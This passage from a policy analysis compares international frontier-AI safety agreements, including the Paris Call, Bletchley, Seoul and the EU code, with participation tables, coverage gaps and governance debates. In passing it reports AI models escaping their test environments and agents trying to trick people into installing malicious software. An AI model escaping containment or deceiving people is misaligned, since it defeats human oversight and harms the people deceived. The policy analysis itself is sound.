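The American government sent a cabinet member, so it apparently considered the subject important. It probably objected to a common international framework, even a voluntary one, although the Paris Call would create no new institution. China, which is not a member of the Network, may have disliked the signatories' plan to rely on it. Both explanations are guesses based on what the two governments had said and done elsewhere.

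Meta had already refused to sign the EU code, saying it created legal uncertainty, and the Paris Call's language on liability and national safety standards could have raised a similar concern. Google's absence is harder to explain, because it had signed the White House pledges of 2023, the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the recent White House accord, and much of the Paris Call repeats what it had already promised. So soon after the accord, both companies may not have wanted to join an initiative that their own government was avoiding. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the same accord but still joined the Paris Call.

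These absences especially weaken the shutdown promise and the alerts. An early warning system that leaves out Google, Meta and every Chinese developer would miss many of the incidents it is meant to catch, unless those companies took part through other arrangements.

### The complaint about risk limits

The French safety group CeSIA argued that the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc pointed out that its signatories had set no shared risk limits. Both criticisms are correct. The word "threshold" does not appear in the text, although the September leaders had wanted states to meet when models crossed one. Verification, another September demand, appears only once in each of the Dutch and Élysée copies, in a list of urgent priorities, and the signatories do not explain how it would be done.

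Macron wrote that everyone's engagement would guarantee the security, in effect relying on the commitments themselves. This is not very reassuring, since several companies weakened the Seoul pledge when it became inconvenient.

A better defence of the Paris Call is that governments cannot set a sensible limit until they can measure against it. The Network's first joint test, in which three institutes gave the same model different scores, supports this. On this view the signatories were right to begin with common tests and a common format for results. The argument would be more convincing if they had set a date for returning to the question of limits.

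A shared limit might also have failed for commercial reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI have indicated that they would pause only if their strongest competitors did so at the same time. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were absent, so a limit agreed in Paris would not have applied to them, and the companies that did attend might have refused to sign.

### The British plan for the G20

The UK wants to bring the larger powers back in. After Macron's meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that the UK intended to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. This plan is more limited than the global agreement Burnham spoke of in September, and probably more achievable.

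The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so an agreement there would cover the home countries of nearly all frontier developers. Eight of its 19 member countries have signed the Call for Control, the Paris Call or both: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Türkiye and the UK. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could insist on a text as mild as the New Delhi declaration. Technical standards may therefore be the most promising subject. The Trump administration has told its testing centre to help industry write voluntary standards, and China takes part in the ISO committee on AI.

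Norway is not a G20 member, but it has stayed involved through the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the British and Norwegian AI ministers signed on 12 November. The ministers want to find ways for their countries' initiatives to reinforce cooperation in multilateral bodies and on international standards. They also agreed to explore sharing good practice on testing between the UK's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, which would give Norway a link to the Network's coordinator without membership.

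The ministers do not mention the G20, and the statement creates no legal rights or duties. It covers joint work on military AI, which the civilian agreements on frontier models leave out. Two friendly governments can evidently discuss that subject more easily than a large group.

In December 2026, companies signed another text, the Dumfries House Principles, named after a country house in Scotland. It is unclear what force the principles have.

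## Participation and scope compared

None of the nine governments in the table below has joined every agreement it could. Among the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed everything open to them, and DeepSeek has signed nothing.

### Who joined which agreement

At Bletchley, governments could join the declaration, the testing statement or both. At Seoul, they could join the leaders' declaration, the ministers' statement or both. Companies could join only the testing statement at Bletchley and only the safety commitments at Seoul. A dash means the agreement takes a different kind of member. The last two columns are based on the launch list on the Finnish president's page and the Dutch government's list of 10 November 2026.

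| | White House pledges | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Network | Paris summit, 2025 | EU code | New Delhi, 2026 | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | Both | Both | Signed | Yes | No | – | Yes | No | No |
| China | – | Declaration | No | Cannot sign yet | No | Yes | – | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | – | Both | Both | Signed | Yes | No | – | Yes | No | Yes |
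| EU | – | Both | Both | Ratified | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | – | Both | Both | Through the EU | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | – | Declaration | Ministers | Cannot sign yet | No | Yes | – | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | – | Both | Both | Signed | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenya | – | Declaration | Ministers | Cannot sign yet | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | – | Declaration | Ministers | Cannot sign yet | No | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No |
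| OpenAI | 2023, 2026 | Testing | Pledge | – | – | – | Whole | Pledge | – | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2023, 2026 | Testing | Pledge | – | – | – | Whole | Pledge | – | Yes |
| Google | 2023, 2026 | Testing | Pledge | – | – | – | Whole | Pledge | – | No |
| Meta | 2023, 2026 | Testing | Pledge | – | – | – | Refused | Pledge | – | No |
| xAI | 2026 | Testing | Pledge | – | – | – | Safety chapter | No | – | No |
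| Microsoft | 2023 | Testing | Pledge | – | – | – | Whole | Pledge | – | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Testing | Pledge | – | – | – | Whole | No | – | Yes |
| Zhipu | No | No | Pledge | – | – | – | No | No | – | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | – | – | – | No | No | – | No |

The G7 code is missing because nobody keeps a list of the companies that follow it.

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only texts that China and the United States both joined. China endorsed three political declarations and consistently stayed out of everything that involved joint testing. The United States joined every government text in the table up to the end of 2024. Since then, under a new president, it has joined only the New Delhi declaration.

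The EU, France and Japan have each missed only one agreement. India and the United Arab Emirates have almost identical records, having joined all the broad declarations but not the Network. Kenya started similarly but joined the Network, so a country can evidently take part in testing without having a frontier developer.

Among the companies, Google and Microsoft have each signed six of the seven texts open to them. Meta and xAI have been more selective. Both signed in Washington and Seoul, but Meta refused to sign the EU code, xAI accepted only one chapter of it, and neither joined the Paris Call, whose signatories want a "predictable regulatory framework". Both seem to prefer commitments that no regulator will check. Zhipu signed only the Seoul text and the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024, which DeepSeek also signed.

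The table cannot include the unpublished American framework of August 2026. According to Fortune's *Baffling* (2026), Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a meeting on 4 August about the draft, but their attendance does not mean they joined the framework.

### What each agreement covers

| Agreement | Systems | Risks | Stages | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
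| White House pledges, 2023 | New generative models above the industry's or the company's best | Weapons, hacking, self-copying, bias, loss of privacy | Mostly before public release | Companies |
| G7 code, 2023 | The most advanced systems | Misuse, security weaknesses, risks to society | Whole life cycle | Developers |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Highly capable general-purpose models and dangerous narrow systems | Misuse and failures of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Whole life cycle, in general terms | Governments and developers |
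| Seoul company pledge, 2024 | Highly capable general-purpose models | Severe risks, as each company defines them | Development and deployment | Companies |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Any AI system | Threats to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Mainly use | States |
| Network, 2024 | Models that members choose to test | Mainly hacking, fraud and weak safeguards | Before and after release | Government institutes |
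| Paris and New Delhi declarations, 2025 and 2026 | AI in general | No severe risks from frontier models | None in particular | Governments |
| EU code and AI Act, 2025 | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | From training onwards, for models on the EU market | Providers |
| Call for Control, 2026 | Frontier models, undefined | Unauthorised access, evaded safeguards, loss of human control | Before deployment | Companies, governments, UN members |
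| White House accord, 2026 | Frontier models | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, unintended access | Training and deployment | Companies and the auditors they hire |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Frontier models, undefined | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control | Training, internal use and deployment | Companies and governments |

Of these texts, only the EU's rules include a numerical threshold that a developer can check before it starts training. In the others, "frontier" is a matter of judgement, so a company can decide that its own model does not qualify.

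Nearly all the texts on frontier models cover hacking, and most cover biological weapons and loss of control. They differ more on which stage of development they cover. In 2023 companies mainly promised checks before release, whereas the accord and the Paris Call both cover training, probably because models had just escaped from their test environments.

### Four hard cases

Governments at Bletchley and companies at Seoul defined frontier AI by what a model can do, so both definitions include an open-weight model that is as capable as the best closed ones. A Seoul signatory has to decide before release whether the risks are tolerable. With an open-weight model, that decision is final, because nobody can recall the copies. The AI Act also applies, despite its exemptions for open-source models, but an order from the AI Office to withdraw the model would come too late to recall copies already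 downloaded.

The wording of other commitments also excludes open-weight models. In 2023 companies agreed to protect "unreleased" weights, so the commitment doesn't cover weights that a company releases deliberately. Developers in the Paris Call will shut down only operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. Institutes can test open-weight models more easily because they don't need anyone's permission.

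The second case is a small model trained on a larger one's outputs. A developer could have its best model write a million worked examples of breaking into computer networks, then train a much smaller model on them. The smaller model might run on a good laptop and still be dangerous. Its training compute would be far below the EU's threshold, because the compute that went into the large model does not count. The European Commission could designate the small model because of its capabilities, but only if it was general-purpose, and a model that did little except hack might not qualify.

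The governments at Bletchley included "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm in their definition of frontier AI. The companies that signed at Seoul six months later used the same definition without that phrase. A specialised hacking model could therefore count as frontier AI for the governments but not for the companies. A small, low-cost imitation of a leading general-purpose model would usually fall outside both definitions, which require a model to "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models.

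Some of these commitments may not cover a model that never leaves the company that developed it. The Call for Control asked for "pre-deployment" testing, but a company could argue that it never deploys such a model. The AI Act's duties fall on a provider that places a model on the EU market, so a company that keeps its model in a Californian laboratory could argue that it has no duties under the Act. The 2023 promise of outside red-teaming applied to public releases, but the promise to protect unreleased weights does cover internal models.

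The Paris Call covers internal models most clearly, because its shutdown promise applies "during training and internal use". The Seoul companies promised not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks were intolerable, and the word "develop" extends that promise to internal models. The White House accord covers training, but a company could dispute whether letting its own engineers use a model counts as deployment. California's SB 53 goes further than most of the international texts by requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

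Military systems are the hardest to bring under these agreements. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and a footnote limits the Paris summit statement to civil uses. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention military systems. The Call for Control says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and comply with international law. Read literally, this covers weapons because it is not limited to civilian AI, but none of the Call's three requests is addressed to an army.

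Company pledges only partly cover military AI. If a Seoul signatory trains a frontier model for a defence ministry, the pledge still applies to the training. Once the ministry runs the model on its own computers, the shutdown promise in the Paris Call no longer works, for the same reason that it fails with open weights. The clearest limit on military AI is outside all these agreements and comes from the United States and China, which have already agreed not to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in 2025.

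### Three developers release a model

Suppose OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each release a comparable general-purpose model on 15 December 2026 and supply it in Europe. Each company used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model, which is 20 times the EU's threshold and twice California's.

| | OpenAI | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| International pledges | Bletchley testing statement, Seoul, EU code, New Delhi, Paris Call | Bletchley testing statement, Seoul, EU code, Paris Call | None |
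| Pledges at home | White House, 2023 and 2026 | None in the table | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
| Institute tests | American centre, under a voluntary agreement; British institute, informally | French, British or other institutes, if Mistral agrees | No agreed access before release; open to anyone if the weights are public |
| EU duties | AI Act, with the code as evidence | AI Act, with the code as evidence | AI Act, without the code |
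| Other legal duties | California's SB 53 | SB 53 might apply if its revenue is above $500 million | Registration with the Chinese authorities |

OpenAI would have made the most promises. It must have a published safety framework, disclose the model's known risks and be able to shut the model down. The American centre should have had a chance to test it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older ones. The agreements provide for evaluations before deployment, but OpenAI could release the model whatever the centre found.

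The White House accord might add little to this release, because the model would come out before the first of the deadlines Stan reported. California's law already applies, and state lawmakers want to keep regulating. The sponsors of three state laws called recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), and noted that agents had tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

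Mistral has made fewer promises, but its home market has the strictest law. The AI Office can read its safety framework, question its staff and test the model. France's institute has no legal right to the model before release, so any test it runs then depends on Mistral's consent. The company promised at Bletchley and again in the Paris Call to cooperate with testing, but both texts leave it room to refuse.

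DeepSeek has made no international promise about its model. It still has the same European duties as the other two if it puts the model on the EU market, which the Commission says includes posting the weights for download there. Because DeepSeek has not signed the code, it would have to explain its own methods to the AI Office. A fine might be hard to collect if DeepSeek had few assets in Europe. If the Chinese developer were Zhipu instead, the Seoul pledge would also apply, although Zhipu missed its deadline for publishing a framework.

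If all three models were equally good at finding flaws in banking software, the American government might learn of this ability in OpenAI's model before its release, but it would have no agreed way to learn of it in the other two until they were public. The AI Office is the only body on the list that could put the same questions to all three companies.

### The case for a small group

Scholars disagree about whether governments should deal with such gaps in a small group or a large one. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp described a dilemma in which strict rules discourage countries from joining, while rules mild enough for everyone to accept may achieve little.

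The case for a small group begins with the fact that few countries train frontier models. Even by a generous test, only eight of the 28 countries at Bletchley did so, and most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. An agreement could therefore leave out more than 180 countries and still cover nearly every frontier model.

Supporters of smaller agreements also argue that fewer parties can agree on more. CSIS thought that the size of the 2025 Paris summit made consensus "much more difficult" than at Bletchley. But at Seoul, the 27 countries that joined the ministers' statement described severe risks in more detail than the ten that joined the leaders' declaration. The host's goals, such as investment in France's case, seem to matter at least as much as how many people attend.

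A small group should also find it easier to share secrets. Governments will not discuss a model's ability to help build a weapon in front of 90 delegations. This is the best practical argument for keeping the Network small, though trust is limited even among its members. The White House, for example, interrupted the British institute's access to new models.

Two proposals describe how a small group of countries could influence outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus proposed one for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his model, countries are tempted to let others pay for cutting emissions, so a voluntary agreement stays small or weak. If members put even a modest tariff on imports from outside the club, many more countries find it worth joining. Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a similar approach for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international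 body would certify countries that properly oversee their AI developers. Members could refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries the specialised chips that developers need.

No agreement since 2023 penalizes outsiders the way Nordhaus's tariff would. A country outside the Network can read most of its guidance for free, and a company outside the Paris Call loses nothing except perhaps goodwill. Access to the EU's market is the nearest equivalent to the tariff, which may be why the AI Act is the only item OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek have in common. Trade restrictions against the United States or China would also be expensive for whoever imposed them.

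The argument's weakest premise is that the small group will include the right countries. Every small group in the participation table lacks China, and the most recent ones lack the United States too. Such a group can restrain its own developers but not their strongest competitors.

### The case for a wide one

Supporters of wide membership argue, as the UN's supporters do, that every country is exposed to the risks and so has a reasonable claim to help write the rules. But countries without AI developers can sign almost any agreement easily, because they have little to change. Ninety signatures on a declaration may show a good deal of interest, but few of those governments would have to do anything differently to comply.

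A stronger point is that new producers may emerge. Training a model of a given ability is getting cheaper, and few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek when companies signed the Seoul commitments. Other countries are also considering developing frontier models. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) reports a plan by Yoshua Bengio and several research institutes for mid-sized economies to pool their computing infrastructure, data and talent.

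Uppsala University (2026), one of the institutions behind the plan, calls these countries "AI bridge powers" and argues that they must otherwise either rely on foreign models, which foreign governments might restrict, or use less AI and fall behind. The worry about restrictions looked well founded by the summer of 2026, after an American order led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide. If the bridge powers succeed, an agreement limited to today's producers will soon leave out the new ones.

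This supports bringing future producers in early, but it doesn't show that every country has to take part. The partnership would be a fairly small group. It could also make the original problem worse by adding another competitor to the race, unless its members accepted strict safety rules from the start. And the widest declarations so far contain so little about frontier models that signing them would hardly restrain a new producer.

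The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* makes the case that wide agreements need not be weak. It calls on governments to ban a few things that nobody should do, such as releasing uncontrolled hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Its organisers argue that even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations back the campaign, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Zhipu, listed under its new name, Z.ai.

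The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. A few weeks before that deadline, they had not done so. The organisers' best example, the understanding on nuclear launch decisions, also fits the opposing argument, because only two governments had to agree to it.

The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Testing an unreleased model for weapons capabilities requires a few governments that trust one another, while warning people about an escaped agent requires as many countries as possible and little secret information. It therefore makes sense for each task to have different members. Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought that separate institutions might organise themselves reasonably well, but wanted someone to monitor whether they did.

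A third task is limiting what companies may develop. A group setting these limits would need to include the United States and China but could otherwise be quite small. Neither a group of friendly democracies nor a general assembly seems suited to this task. The reported deal between the United States and China on AI incidents is the closest any countries have come to starting on such limits. Kenya, India and other countries would at least have limits they could join, though they would still have their current complaint that two powerful countries had settled the terms without them.
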